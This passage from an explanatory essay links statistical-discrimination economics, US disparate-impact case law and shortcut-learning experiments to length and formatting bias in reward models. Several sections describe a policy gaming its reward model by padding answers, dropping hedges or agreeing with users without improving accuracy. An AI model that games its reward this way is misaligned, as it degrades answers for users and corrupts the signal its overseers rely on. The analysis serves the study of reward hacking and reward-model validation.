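Echenique and Li suggest that this may help explain the mixed results of programmes that train managers to slow down and think to avoid bias. They also find that a quota removes the unequal outcome without creating a patronizing one. Their model depends on the two workers competing for a single promotion. When an employer deals with each worker separately, as in Coate and Loury's model, favouring one of two identical workers is no longer most profitable, except by coincidence.

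Like the employer, a rater comparing two answers picks a single winner. But the candidates' separate choices of how hard to try have no counterpart here, and often the same policy wrote both answers. The employer's plan when the difference in quality is fixed is the part of the model that applies best to raters. In that case, favouritism falls when attention takes less effort. In the example, an employer for whom attention takes too much effort always promotes Michael. As the effort needed falls towards zero, however, Michael's share of the ties falls only to about 73%, because the employer loses nothing by choosing either of two equal candidates. A rater for whom attention takes very little effort could therefore still favour the longer of two equally good answers, such as the two about exercise, without often choosing a worse one.

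Long and short answers may also differ in quality before incentives have any effect. Onuchic describes work by Bartoš and colleagues in which costly attention can amplify existing quality differences between groups.

### Groups that employers rarely try

Mistaken beliefs can also persist for lack of feedback, as Bohren and colleagues noted. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a series of firms that each hire one worker. Firms see each candidate's characteristics, such as exam scores, but must learn from past hires how these relate to skill. They estimate this relationship separately for each group because they think a recommendation letter, for example, may mean different things in different groups. The relationship is actually the same across groups.

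Suppose the first few minority hires do badly by chance. Firms then underestimate the group and prefer other candidates, so they gather no new evidence about the minority and their estimate stays too low. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, the belief is false, and the minority's skills never change.

Whether firms correct the mistake depends on how many candidates they choose from. If one candidate from each group applies for every job, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the firm hires the minority candidate despite the low estimate, and the new evidence from that hire helps the estimate recover. With many majority candidates, at least one nearly always looks better than the minority candidate. Komiyama and Noda prove that it doesn't take many for the mistake to persist. With one minority candidate per job and 1,000 hires, just over ten majority candidates are enough to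 create a substantial risk that firms never hire from the minority again. In their simulations, this almost never happened with two candidates from each group, but it became more common as the number of majority candidates rose to 10, 30 and 100.

The kind of evidence employers receive also affects whether early differences in treatment last. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which employers learn about workers either from good news, such as a breakthrough, or from bad news, such as a serious mistake. Small early differences correct themselves over time when employers learn from good news, but when they learn from bad news, the differences can grow until two nearly identical workers have very different careers. Fact-checking is probably closer to learning from bad news, since it mostly turns up errors.

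Komiyama and Noda's remedies make firms gather the missing evidence. One is a subsidy for hiring from a group that firms know little about. It ends once they have enough data. Another is the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview at least one candidate from each group. This works well only if interviews reveal a lot, because an underestimated candidate has to make a strong enough impression to overcome the firm's low estimate. A permanent rule also takes interview places from better candidates. In the simulations, a Rooney Rule that ended after 100 hires gave fairer and more efficient results than either a permanent rule or none.

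### Any answer can join the favoured group

Models of hiring don't transfer directly to reward models, mainly because a policy can easily make any answer longer, whereas workers in Arrow's model can't change their race or sex to get a better wage. Economists have occasionally studied groups that people can choose to join, such as clubs.

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) distinguishes observable traits that applicants can't change, such as age, from signals, which they can change. A signal such as a degree can stay informative only if it costs abler applicants less to acquire. If it costs everyone the same small amount, everyone acquires it, and employers learn nothing from it.

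Length may once have met Spence's condition, because people with more to report find it easier to write long answers. But a policy can easily pad an answer whether its content is good or bad. The only obvious deterrent is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which depends on how unlikely that model was to write the padded answer, not directly on whether the answer is correct. The penalty limits how much the policy pads, but it doesn't deter padding more when the answer is bad.

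Suppose half of the answers are short, with an average quality of 0, and half are long, with an average quality of 1. An evaluator is right to favour the long ones somewhat. A policy then starts padding short answers without improving them. When it has padded half of them, the average quality of long answers falls to 0.67. When it has padded them all, the average is 0.5, and length no longer helps to rank the answers because every answer is long.

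A reward model with fixed weights doesn't adjust to this change. Suppose it gives equal weight to its reading of an answer and to the old average for answers of that length. The padded answers then get an average score of 0.5, although their average quality is still 0. The average score across all answers rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while average quality stays at 0.5.

In Coate and Loury's model, employers' confidence in a group leads more of its members to qualify, which justifies the confidence. Rewarding length tends to do the opposite, by making long answers worse on average than they were. If the policy lengthens its answers by adding correct and useful details, however, the answers improve, which partly justifies the bonus. But padding of the same length earns the same bonus and requires no additional knowledge.

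The same applies to the other proxies. A policy can drop its hedges, add bullet points or agree with the user without making its answers more accurate.

### When the belief could still confirm itself

A self-confirming loop can still form if the policy stops writing short answers. In the earlier example with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, a modest bonus for length led the policy to write the padded version about 98% of the time. If developers collect new labels by drawing pairs at random from that policy, only about 39 pairs in 1,000 contain both a padded and a concise answer, compared with 500 when the policy wrote both equally often. Raters therefore get few chances to learn that a concise answer can be better.

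The few short answers that remain may also be unusually bad. A policy that has learned to write at length might be brief mainly when it refuses a request or has no useful answer. Raters would then be right to prefer the long answers they see, and a reward model trained on their choices would keep its bonus for length. As with Komiyama and Noda's minority candidates, evidence about good short answers would be missing because the policy rarely produces them.

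A mechanism like Coate and Loury's could also operate here. Reinforcement learning improves the kinds of answers that a policy produces during training. A policy that almost never writes concise answers gets little practice at choosing which facts to keep, so its concise answers could end up worse than they would have been with more practice. The belief that short answers are poor would then be true of this policy, partly because of the reward itself.

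A developer can break this loop more easily than an employer can. Coate and Loury observe that an employer who knew that its own standards shaped workers' investments would experiment with different standards. A developer is in that position, since its reward model alone may determine what the policy learns. It can ask the policy or another model for concise answers and have raters compare them with long ones. But as with the Rooney Rule, this helps only if the raters check the content carefully enough to change their minds.

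## When disparate-impact law forbids a predictive proxy

American employment law sometimes forbids employers from judging applicants by a trait that helps predict how well they will do the job. Much of disparate-impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 U.S. Supreme Court decision under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

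### The diploma at Duke Power

Duke Power's generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees when the case began, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. Since 1955 it had also required a high-school diploma from anyone it hired into those other departments.

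On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company added two aptitude tests for new employees, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. It soon let existing workers without a diploma transfer to better jobs if they passed both. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of them would have failed.

The pass rates in the Court's opinion come from outside Duke Power's plant. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In another case, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

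The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, later adopted a rule of thumb for such figures. The agency divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio is 12/34, or 0.35, for the diploma and 6/58, or 0.10, for the tests.

The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in failure rates when most people pass. If 98% of one group and 80% of another pass a test, the ratio is 0.82, above the 0.8 threshold, although members of the second group fail ten times as often. The rule also doesn't show whether a gap is justified. If raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the ratio for short answers is 40/60, or 0.67, whether the longer answers are better or only padded.

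Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted good work. A vice-president testified that the company had expected them to improve the workforce generally. But the white employees it had hired without diplomas, before it required them, kept performing well. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white workers as of all white workers. If diplomas had predicted success at the plant, graduates should have won more than their share of promotions.

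The lower courts had found that the company didn't intend to discriminate when it adopted the requirements, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court didn't dispute this finding but ruled against the company because Congress had directed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not only the motives behind them. Black workers in North Carolina had attended inferior segregated schools, so requiring a diploma could preserve the effects of earlier discrimination.

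Disparate-impact law is easier to apply to reward models than a rule about intent would be, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a network prefers longer responses or has a mistaken belief about length.

### The three steps

The U.S. Supreme Court made disparate-impact cases harder for workers to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Antonio* (1989). Under that decision, an employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers then had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress overturned that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, according to HR-Guide's legal reference page *EEO*.

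The current law, which the EEOC publishes as *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, sets out three steps in section 2000e-2(k):

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

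At each step, the party with the burden must both produce evidence and persuade the court. An employer in Duke Power's position, with no study of whether its requirements predict job performance, therefore loses at the second step.

A proxy that does predict performance is most at risk at the third step. Suppose 80% of the people a company hires with a diploma rule do well, and a work-sample test would achieve the same 80% with less disparate impact. The company then can't justify keeping the diploma rule. If the test would achieve only 78%, the outcome depends on how much accuracy an alternative may sacrifice, and the section doesn't give a figure. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes the same dispute in lending, where some argue that a lender may reject a fairer model if it predicts repayment less accurately. Researchers have begun using algorithms to search for alternatives.

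The worker normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the impact. But if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. A reward model's score would probably qualify for this treatment, since the model computes it from many internal numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own.

The law also limits what an employer can do about a disparate impact. Under section 2000e-2(l), employers may not adjust test scores or use different pass marks by race or sex. The employer in Phelps's model does something very similar when it turns the same test score into different estimates for different groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New Haven had violated Title VII by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion test because of their racial pattern.

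### Validation against supervisors' opinions

*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) shows what kind of evidence an employer needs at the second step. The company required applicants for skilled jobs at its paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, to pass two general ability tests. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were related to the work.

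The psychologist spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision. In each of ten job groups, two supervisors ranked the workers against one another without knowing their test scores. The psychologist then calculated how closely the scores matched the rankings. The study covered 105 workers, only four of them Black.

The trial court accepted the study as proof, but the U.S. Supreme Court found four faults in it. Developers might make much the same four mistakes when testing a reward model.

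| Fault in Albemarle's study | Counterpart in testing a reward model |
|---|---|
| The tests matched the rankings in some job groups but not in others | The model agrees with raters on some subjects but not on others |
| The supervisors had only a vague standard for ranking workers | Raters choose the "better" answer without shared criteria |
| The study covered jobs near the top of the ladder, but the tests screened people for jobs lower down | Developers test the model on pairs of strong answers, but it also has to detect weak ones |
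| The workers were experienced and nearly all white, whereas applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white | Developers test the model on existing answers, then use it to score those of a newly trained policy |

The results for individual job groups were erratic. One test had two forms that were supposed to be interchangeable. Among six woodyard workers, the correlation with the supervisors' rankings was 1.00 for one form and −0.25 for the other.

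The second fault matters most for reward models. Albemarle had asked its supervisors which workers "did a better job", even when the workers did different jobs. The Court objected that nobody could know which criteria the supervisors had used, or whether they had applied any consistently. The EEOC's guidelines allowed supervisors' rankings, so the Court didn't rule them out, but it expected employers to collect them with much more care.

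Developers often validate a reward model by checking how well it predicts raters' choices on pairs not used in training. A model that matches 80% of these choices has passed the same kind of test as Albemarle's, because it predicts evaluators' opinions. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models that both reached about 80%, although one rewarded confident specifics and the other rewarded displays of diligence.

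Albemarle's evidence was better in one respect, because its supervisors didn't know the test scores, so the scores couldn't have influenced their rankings. But a rater sees how long an answer is while judging it, so length can influence the label, and more labels from the same kind of rater won't reveal the problem.

The obvious remedy is to validate the reward model against a more direct measure of performance, such as whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. This is harder for advice or essays, where careful judgment may be the best evidence available. For these, the Court's complaint about vague standards suggests giving raters specific criteria and recording their reasons, neither of which is part of an ordinary preference label.

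### A fair total with an unfair part

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned an employer whose test disadvantaged Black candidates but whose overall results favoured them. Connecticut required candidates for permanent supervisor jobs in its welfare agency to pass a written exam. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, giving a four-fifths ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years failed the exam and sued.

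About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates from among the successful ones. These were 22.9% of all the Black candidates who had taken part and 13.5% of the white ones. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

The Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each employee's opportunity to compete, so the state couldn't make up for excluding these four people by treating other Black candidates well. The state would have to show that the exam measured skills the job required.

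Developers can face a similar problem when two biases in a reward model cancel out. Suppose the model gives an answer 0.4 points for being long and subtracts 0.4 for using a list. If every long answer in the developer's collection contains a list, long and short answers of equal quality will get equal scores, and a test of the overall results would find no length bias.

But a policy can gain the 0.4 points by writing long answers without lists. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of such an answer against a short one without a list would rise by a factor of about 55. The policy can learn to exploit each component separately, which is reason enough for developers to test the components as well as the total. The majority's reason doesn't apply here, because answers have no right to compete on equal terms.

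### When the generalisation is true

Duke Power lost partly because it couldn't show that a diploma predicted job performance. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had much better evidence for its proxy, an employee's sex. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department required its 2,000 female employees to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the statistics but held that the practice violated Title VII.

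This was disparate treatment, because the department used sex openly. Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination under the current statute, although Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs in which sex, religion or national origin is a genuine qualification. The Court reasoned that the law protects individuals, and that many of the women would die earlier than the average man. Those women would have taken home less pay because of their sex and received nothing extra in return.

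In Phelps's terms, γ was 0 because the department had no individual measure of how long a person would live. The best estimate for each employee was then the average for their sex, and the optimal weight on sex was the full difference between the two averages. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in part, argued essentially this when he said that an employer should be free to use reliable statistics when it can't measure the individual. Justice Blackmun similarly contrasted pensions with hiring, where an employer can test applicants before choosing between them.

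The majority replied that grouping risks always makes some people subsidise others, as healthy employees do in a medical plan. It also left the department free to set aside equal amounts for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market. Burger found this odd, since the companies selling those pensions could still use separate tables for men and women.

### What makes a feature a proxy for a protected trait

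After *Manhart*, an employer might stop using sex or race and use a correlated feature instead. Lawyers and computer scientists call such a feature a proxy for the protected trait. In lending, for example, a postcode may be a proxy for race. Economists usually call the protected trait itself the proxy, as Phelps does when he treats race as a proxy for productivity.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) found that researchers condemn proxy discrimination almost unanimously but disagree about what it is. Under the broadest definition, any feature that correlates with the protected trait is a proxy for it. Other definitions require that the model use the feature. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz add that the model must use it because it can stand in for the protected trait.

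Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes only because flooding in some areas leads homeowners to default. If the flooded areas also have more Black residents, postcode is a proxy for race under the broad definition but not under Prince and Schwarcz's, because the model would use postcodes even if flooding had no connection with race.

Tschantz also describes a model that uses one feature because another is forbidden. The two features needn't correlate. If either would be enough for accurate predictions, forbidding one leads the model to use the other. A reward model could do the same when a developer removes length, so a search for features that correlate with length might miss the replacement.

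For lending, Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test that looks at a feature's most revealing values. It flags a feature if, among people with some value of it, the share who belong to the protected group reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more likely its members are than other people to have that value. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, but only 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would hardly ever detect proxies for the smaller group.

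The test can catch a feature that correlates weakly with group membership overall but nearly reveals it for a few people. It doesn't show, however, whether a flagged feature is also legitimate evidence. Sharma notes that lenders treat credit scores as acceptable even though the scores differ between demographic groups.

### The statute and its enforcement in 2026

As of December 2026, the three steps remain in Title VII, which an executive order can't repeal, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing them. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directing all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including section 2000e-2, and to review their pending cases and existing court settlements.

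Several agencies took further steps in 2026:

- In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*.
- In July, the Education Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rule for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
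- In August, the Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of the doctrine, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

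The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are apparently the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion goes furthest, because it reinterprets the statute itself. As Knappenberger describes it, the office would treat workplace requirements as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, so an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Under that standard, the Duke Power vice-president's general belief in diplomas might have been enough to justify requiring them. An alternative would also have to serve the employer's purpose equally well, so the 78% work-sample test from the earlier example would not qualify.

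The office's opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind courts, and workers can still bring their own suits under Title VII, as employees did in *Griggs*, *Albemarle* and *Teal*. Such suits may now be harder to win, because the Court relied heavily on the EEOC's guidelines in *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the existing law also covers AI systems that screen job applicants, and that it is one of the few tools available until Congress passes new laws.

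States also have their own disparate-impact rules. The Texas provision, which appears in FindLaw's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases*, is much like the federal one. A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective from January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. California regulations, effective from October 2025, apply the state's employment-discrimination law to automated decision systems. In his order, Trump told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, so some of these rules may face challenges.

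### Reasons for giving up accuracy

There are three main moral reasons for forbidding an employer to use an accurate proxy, and the first two come from court opinions. The first, from *Manhart*, is that people deserve to be treated as individuals. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every prediction, since even an employer who relies on a test score is generalising from how people with that score usually perform to how this applicant will. The Court objected only to predictions based on the classifications that Title VII prohibits, such as race and sex, so the principle can't by itself explain why those classifications are special.

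Part of the explanation is that some proxies compound an earlier injustice. North Carolina gave Black children worse schools, and Duke Power's diploma rule then put the same people at a further disadvantage. In *Teal*, the Court quoted an earlier opinion about the danger that childhood disadvantages beyond people's control would become a "cumulative and invidious burden" for life. This reason applies even if the diploma predicts performance. It's weaker for women's longer lives, which aren't obviously an injustice to women.

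A third reason is that a proxy used by most employers can keep a group out of good jobs for generations, even if one employer's use of it may do little harm. In Coate and Loury's model, this can happen without anyone making a mistake, because employers' low expectations of a group discourage its members from becoming qualified. The proxy's accuracy is then a poor defence of using it, since its use produces the differences that make it accurate.

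Critics usually reply that ignoring useful information wastes talent and burdens other people. In the executive order, Trump argued that the threat of lawsuits keeps employers from using job-related tests, so applicants miss the jobs that suit them best. He also argued that disparate-impact liability undermines the principle of individual treatment, because employers who fear it will balance their workforces by race.

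*Teal* weakens this last argument somewhat, because an employer can't defend an unjustified test by balancing the final numbers. But employers might still balance them to make a lawsuit less likely. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights says the order fundamentally misunderstands the law.

In Phelps's model, how much accuracy an employer loses by ignoring group membership depends on how well it can measure each person. The efficiency argument is therefore strong for pensions, where nobody can know in advance how long an employee will live, and weak for an orchestra that can listen to each player. It doesn't support Duke Power's requirements, because the company had no evidence that they improved its choices. In such cases, disparate-impact law and efficiency favour the same result. Burrows similarly describes the law's basic test as whether a screening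 device measures what the job requires.

### When the things sorted are answers

None of the three moral reasons applies to answers. A low score doesn't wrong a short answer, which has suffered no earlier injustice and doesn't belong to a group whose standing in society matters. If length improves a reward model's estimate of quality, the developer has no duty to short answers to ignore length.

The reasons for forbidding a predictive proxy do apply when a feature of the answer is tied to a group of people. For example, if a reward model gives lower scores to a dialect, its speakers may have a complaint even if the dialect accurately predicts raters' choices. Those choices may reflect a prejudice against the speakers, which a policy trained on the reward model would learn and repeat to its users. Length and list formatting are not as closely linked to a protected group.

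A reward model's preference for long or confident answers can also harm users, but their complaint is usually about quality, that the answer was wrong or wasted their time. So for most proxies in this setting, any argument against using an accurate one has to be about accuracy, and in particular whether the proxy will stay accurate once a policy trains on the scores.

The legal procedure is still useful here because much of it tests whether a practice achieves its purpose. A developer can compare how often a reward model picks long and short answers, check whether the difference matches an independent measure of quality, and look for another reward model that is equally accurate but relies less on length. The developer can do this without an outside complaint, but nobody forces it to, whereas Albemarle commissioned its study only because it was about to go on trial.

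Developers can also adjust the scores directly, which Title VII forbids employers to do. They can subtract points from long answers without treating anyone unfairly. But if long answers are better on average, removing the whole bonus for length makes the estimates less accurate. To remove only the excess, a developer has to know how much better long answers are and how reliably the reward model can judge their content, and neither can be determined from raters' choices alone.

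## Controlled experiments on whether learning systems weight proxies optimally

Nobody can calculate the optimal weight for length in real preference data. Researchers who generate their own data choose what each feature predicts, so they can calculate a proxy's optimal weight and compare it with the weight a trained system gives the proxy.

### Predictive value and availability

A network may rely on a feature because it predicts the label or because it is easy to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) called this ease of extraction "availability" and built a task in which they could vary it without changing what the feature predicts.

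Each example in the task belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden features. The core feature indicates the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature does so at most 90% of the time. The network receives only a list of 100 numbers that mix the two features. To make the shortcut more available, Hermann and colleagues scaled up its contribution to those numbers, in some runs to 64 times that of the core feature. Scaling adds no information, so the optimal weight on the shortcut stays the same.

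The optimal weight on the shortcut usually isn't zero. When the two features are as closely correlated as in the experiment, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time should get about 40% as much weight as the core feature, and using both raises accuracy from 90% to 90.7%. At the same correlation, a shortcut that is right 78% of the time should get no weight, because it adds no information to the core feature. A feature's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves predictions.

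After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, then subtracted the same difference for an ideal classifier. They call the result shortcut bias, and it is zero for a network that relies on the two features as the ideal classifier does.

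When both features were 90% accurate, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough scaling, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less accurate. One trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53, out of a maximum of 1.

The bias also depended on the network's design. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, came close to the ideal classifier. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and adding more layers increased it, even though the training data stayed the same.

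Hermann and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a linear network, availability makes no difference to which feature matters more. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

availability × separation

where separation is how far an average example lies from the boundary between the classes. It is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The shortcut therefore overtakes the core feature once it is about 1.24 times as available. The proof uses several approximations, so this threshold is rough.

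The researchers found the same pattern in images. They trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. They also trained networks to recognise birds in photographs where the background often matched the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched photographs fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes networks that learned from a few coarse components of an image, even though the many fine-grained ones predicted better.

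Phelps's formula has no term for availability. The networks relied more on features with higher predictive value, as his model predicts, but they could give two equally predictive features very different weights.

### Why training learns easy features first

Gradient training changes a network's weights in small steps that each reduce the current error. Once the network learns an easy feature, fewer errors remain from which it could learn a harder one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that this effect can stop a small network from learning the harder feature.

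Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, a rule known as XOR. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in most examples, and the rest are noise. The XOR rule is always right, but it's hard to find because neither of the first two numbers alone helps predict the label.

The shortcut correlates with the label directly, which gives it a head start over XOR by a factor of roughly √d. The network's weight on the shortcut then grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples produce almost no error, so further training on them does little to help it learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up right on nearly all ordinary examples and wrong on nearly all exceptions. Without the shortcut, roughly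 the same amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR.

If exceptions are more common, XOR can catch up. In a simplified version with one unit, the weight on the shortcut first settles where the network's confidence matches the shortcut's accuracy, which is optimal for a predictor that uses only the shortcut. The errors on the exceptions then let XOR grow until it overtakes the shortcut. If XOR starts at a strength of 0.01, overtaking it takes nearly five times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1%. Reliance on a shortcut can therefore depend on when the developer stops training. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, networks that learned XOR still kept the shortcut.

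How developers feed data to the network may matter too. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), using the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts, whereas using small random batches favours the features that are always right. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trains on batches, but their proof requires very large ones, which remove most of the randomness, so the two results may be compatible.

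A network can also rely heavily on a shortcut without over-relying on it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on examples that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The networks learn the shortcut faster, and it keeps more influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, the final weight on the feature that identifies a cluster is

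weight = πm / (v + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. As in Phelps's formula, noise makes the more common group count for more.

These weights minimise squared error on the training data for a linear predictor, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased. Such a network will still fail on new examples where the shortcut no longer holds, so these failures alone are not enough to show over-reliance.

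Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found something similar in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained Transformers to apply logical rules to strings of bits, flipping some bits at random but leaving the labels correct. For many randomly chosen rules, the Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on inputs with flipped bits but failed to learn the true rule, so they made avoidable mistakes on clean inputs. The best rule for noisy inputs is usually simpler than the true one. An employer would make the same kind of mistake by learning how much to trust a noisy test and then trusting it no more after it improved.

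### Partners chosen by colour or conduct

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested statistical discrimination directly, using software agents that learned by trial and error to choose partners in a game. Six players, each purple or teal, pair up to row across a river and collect apples. Some players paddle, which moves the boat quickly if both partners do it. Others flail, which slows the boat and penalises a partner who is paddling. An agent can see a player's colour immediately but has to watch a race to see whether the player paddles or flails. To use this information later, it also has to recognise the player's badge, a pattern of four pixels.

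Each agent trained in a community of 20 players with fixed habits, ten who paddled and ten who flailed. The researchers varied how well a player's colour predicted its behaviour. In some communities colour predicted nothing, and in the most biased ones every player of one colour paddled and every player of the other flailed. The researchers then tested the agents among new players whose colour did not predict their behaviour.

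The discrimination index compares how much an agent sorts partners by colour with how much it sorts them by conduct. An agent that chooses only by colour scores between about 28 and 48, and one that chooses only by conduct scores between −48 and −28. Random choices give a score between −10 and 10.

Agents from more biased communities discriminated more, roughly in proportion to the bias. The researchers had expected a sudden jump, because an agent that knows nothing else about the players should always choose purple if purple players are even slightly more likely to paddle. The agents responded too little to weak correlations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents were hedging, because each game included only five players from the community and colour was a less reliable guide in such small samples.

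The researchers also compared agents with and without a memory of earlier races:

| Memory | Races per game | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

In the two-race games, memory made no difference to the first choice of partner, because no one had rowed yet. By the last race, agents with memory discriminated less than they had at the start, while agents without it discriminated more. This fits Phelps's prediction that reliance on a proxy falls as direct information improves. Agents also discriminated less in longer games, where choosing a bad first partner matters less.

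Even with memory and eight races, the agents didn't learn to ignore colour reliably. In a simplified version of the game where half of first partners paddle, a player who sticks with a partner regardless of conduct earns 12 points over eight races. A player who drops bad partners but keeps choosing by colour earns 21, and one who also watches everyone else row earns 22.5. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues judged that all their agents behaved more like the first player than the other two, although the agents could see how everyone rowed.

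### Language models ranking simulated patients

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured over-reliance on proxies in four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model had to decide which of two simulated patients should get priority. In the main experiment, twelve numbers described each patient. Eight always contributed to the patient's risk. The other four were proxies whose values differed between two groups, although the prompt never mentioned the groups. Wu and Xiao set how much, if at all, the proxies contributed to risk. The prompt included eighty other patients with their risk scores, from which the model could infer how the numbers related to risk.

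To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and recorded how much this changed the probability that the model chose that patient. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same eighty examples and made the same replacements. They gave the regression an advantage by building in the noise level of the scores and the fact that risk was a weighted sum of the fields, but they didn't build in which fields mattered.

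When the proxies contributed nothing to risk, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. Sonnet's was about 21 percentage points, DeepSeek's 24, Qwen's 25 and GPT's 29. Chance correlations in the examples don't seem to explain the models' reliance. In a separate test, Wu and Xiao gave the proxies names related to neighbourhoods and occupations, and built the examples so that no proxy had a linear correlation with risk. Sonnet's reliance was still 15.7 points, compared with −1.0 for the regression.

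Wu and Xiao then increased the proxies' contribution in steps, until the proxies accounted for about a third of the variation in risk. The regression's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points, but the language models' reliance hardly changed. A model that adjusted as much as the regression would have a slope of 1. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. GPT's answers varied more between runs, and its slope was 0.28 in a repeated measurement.

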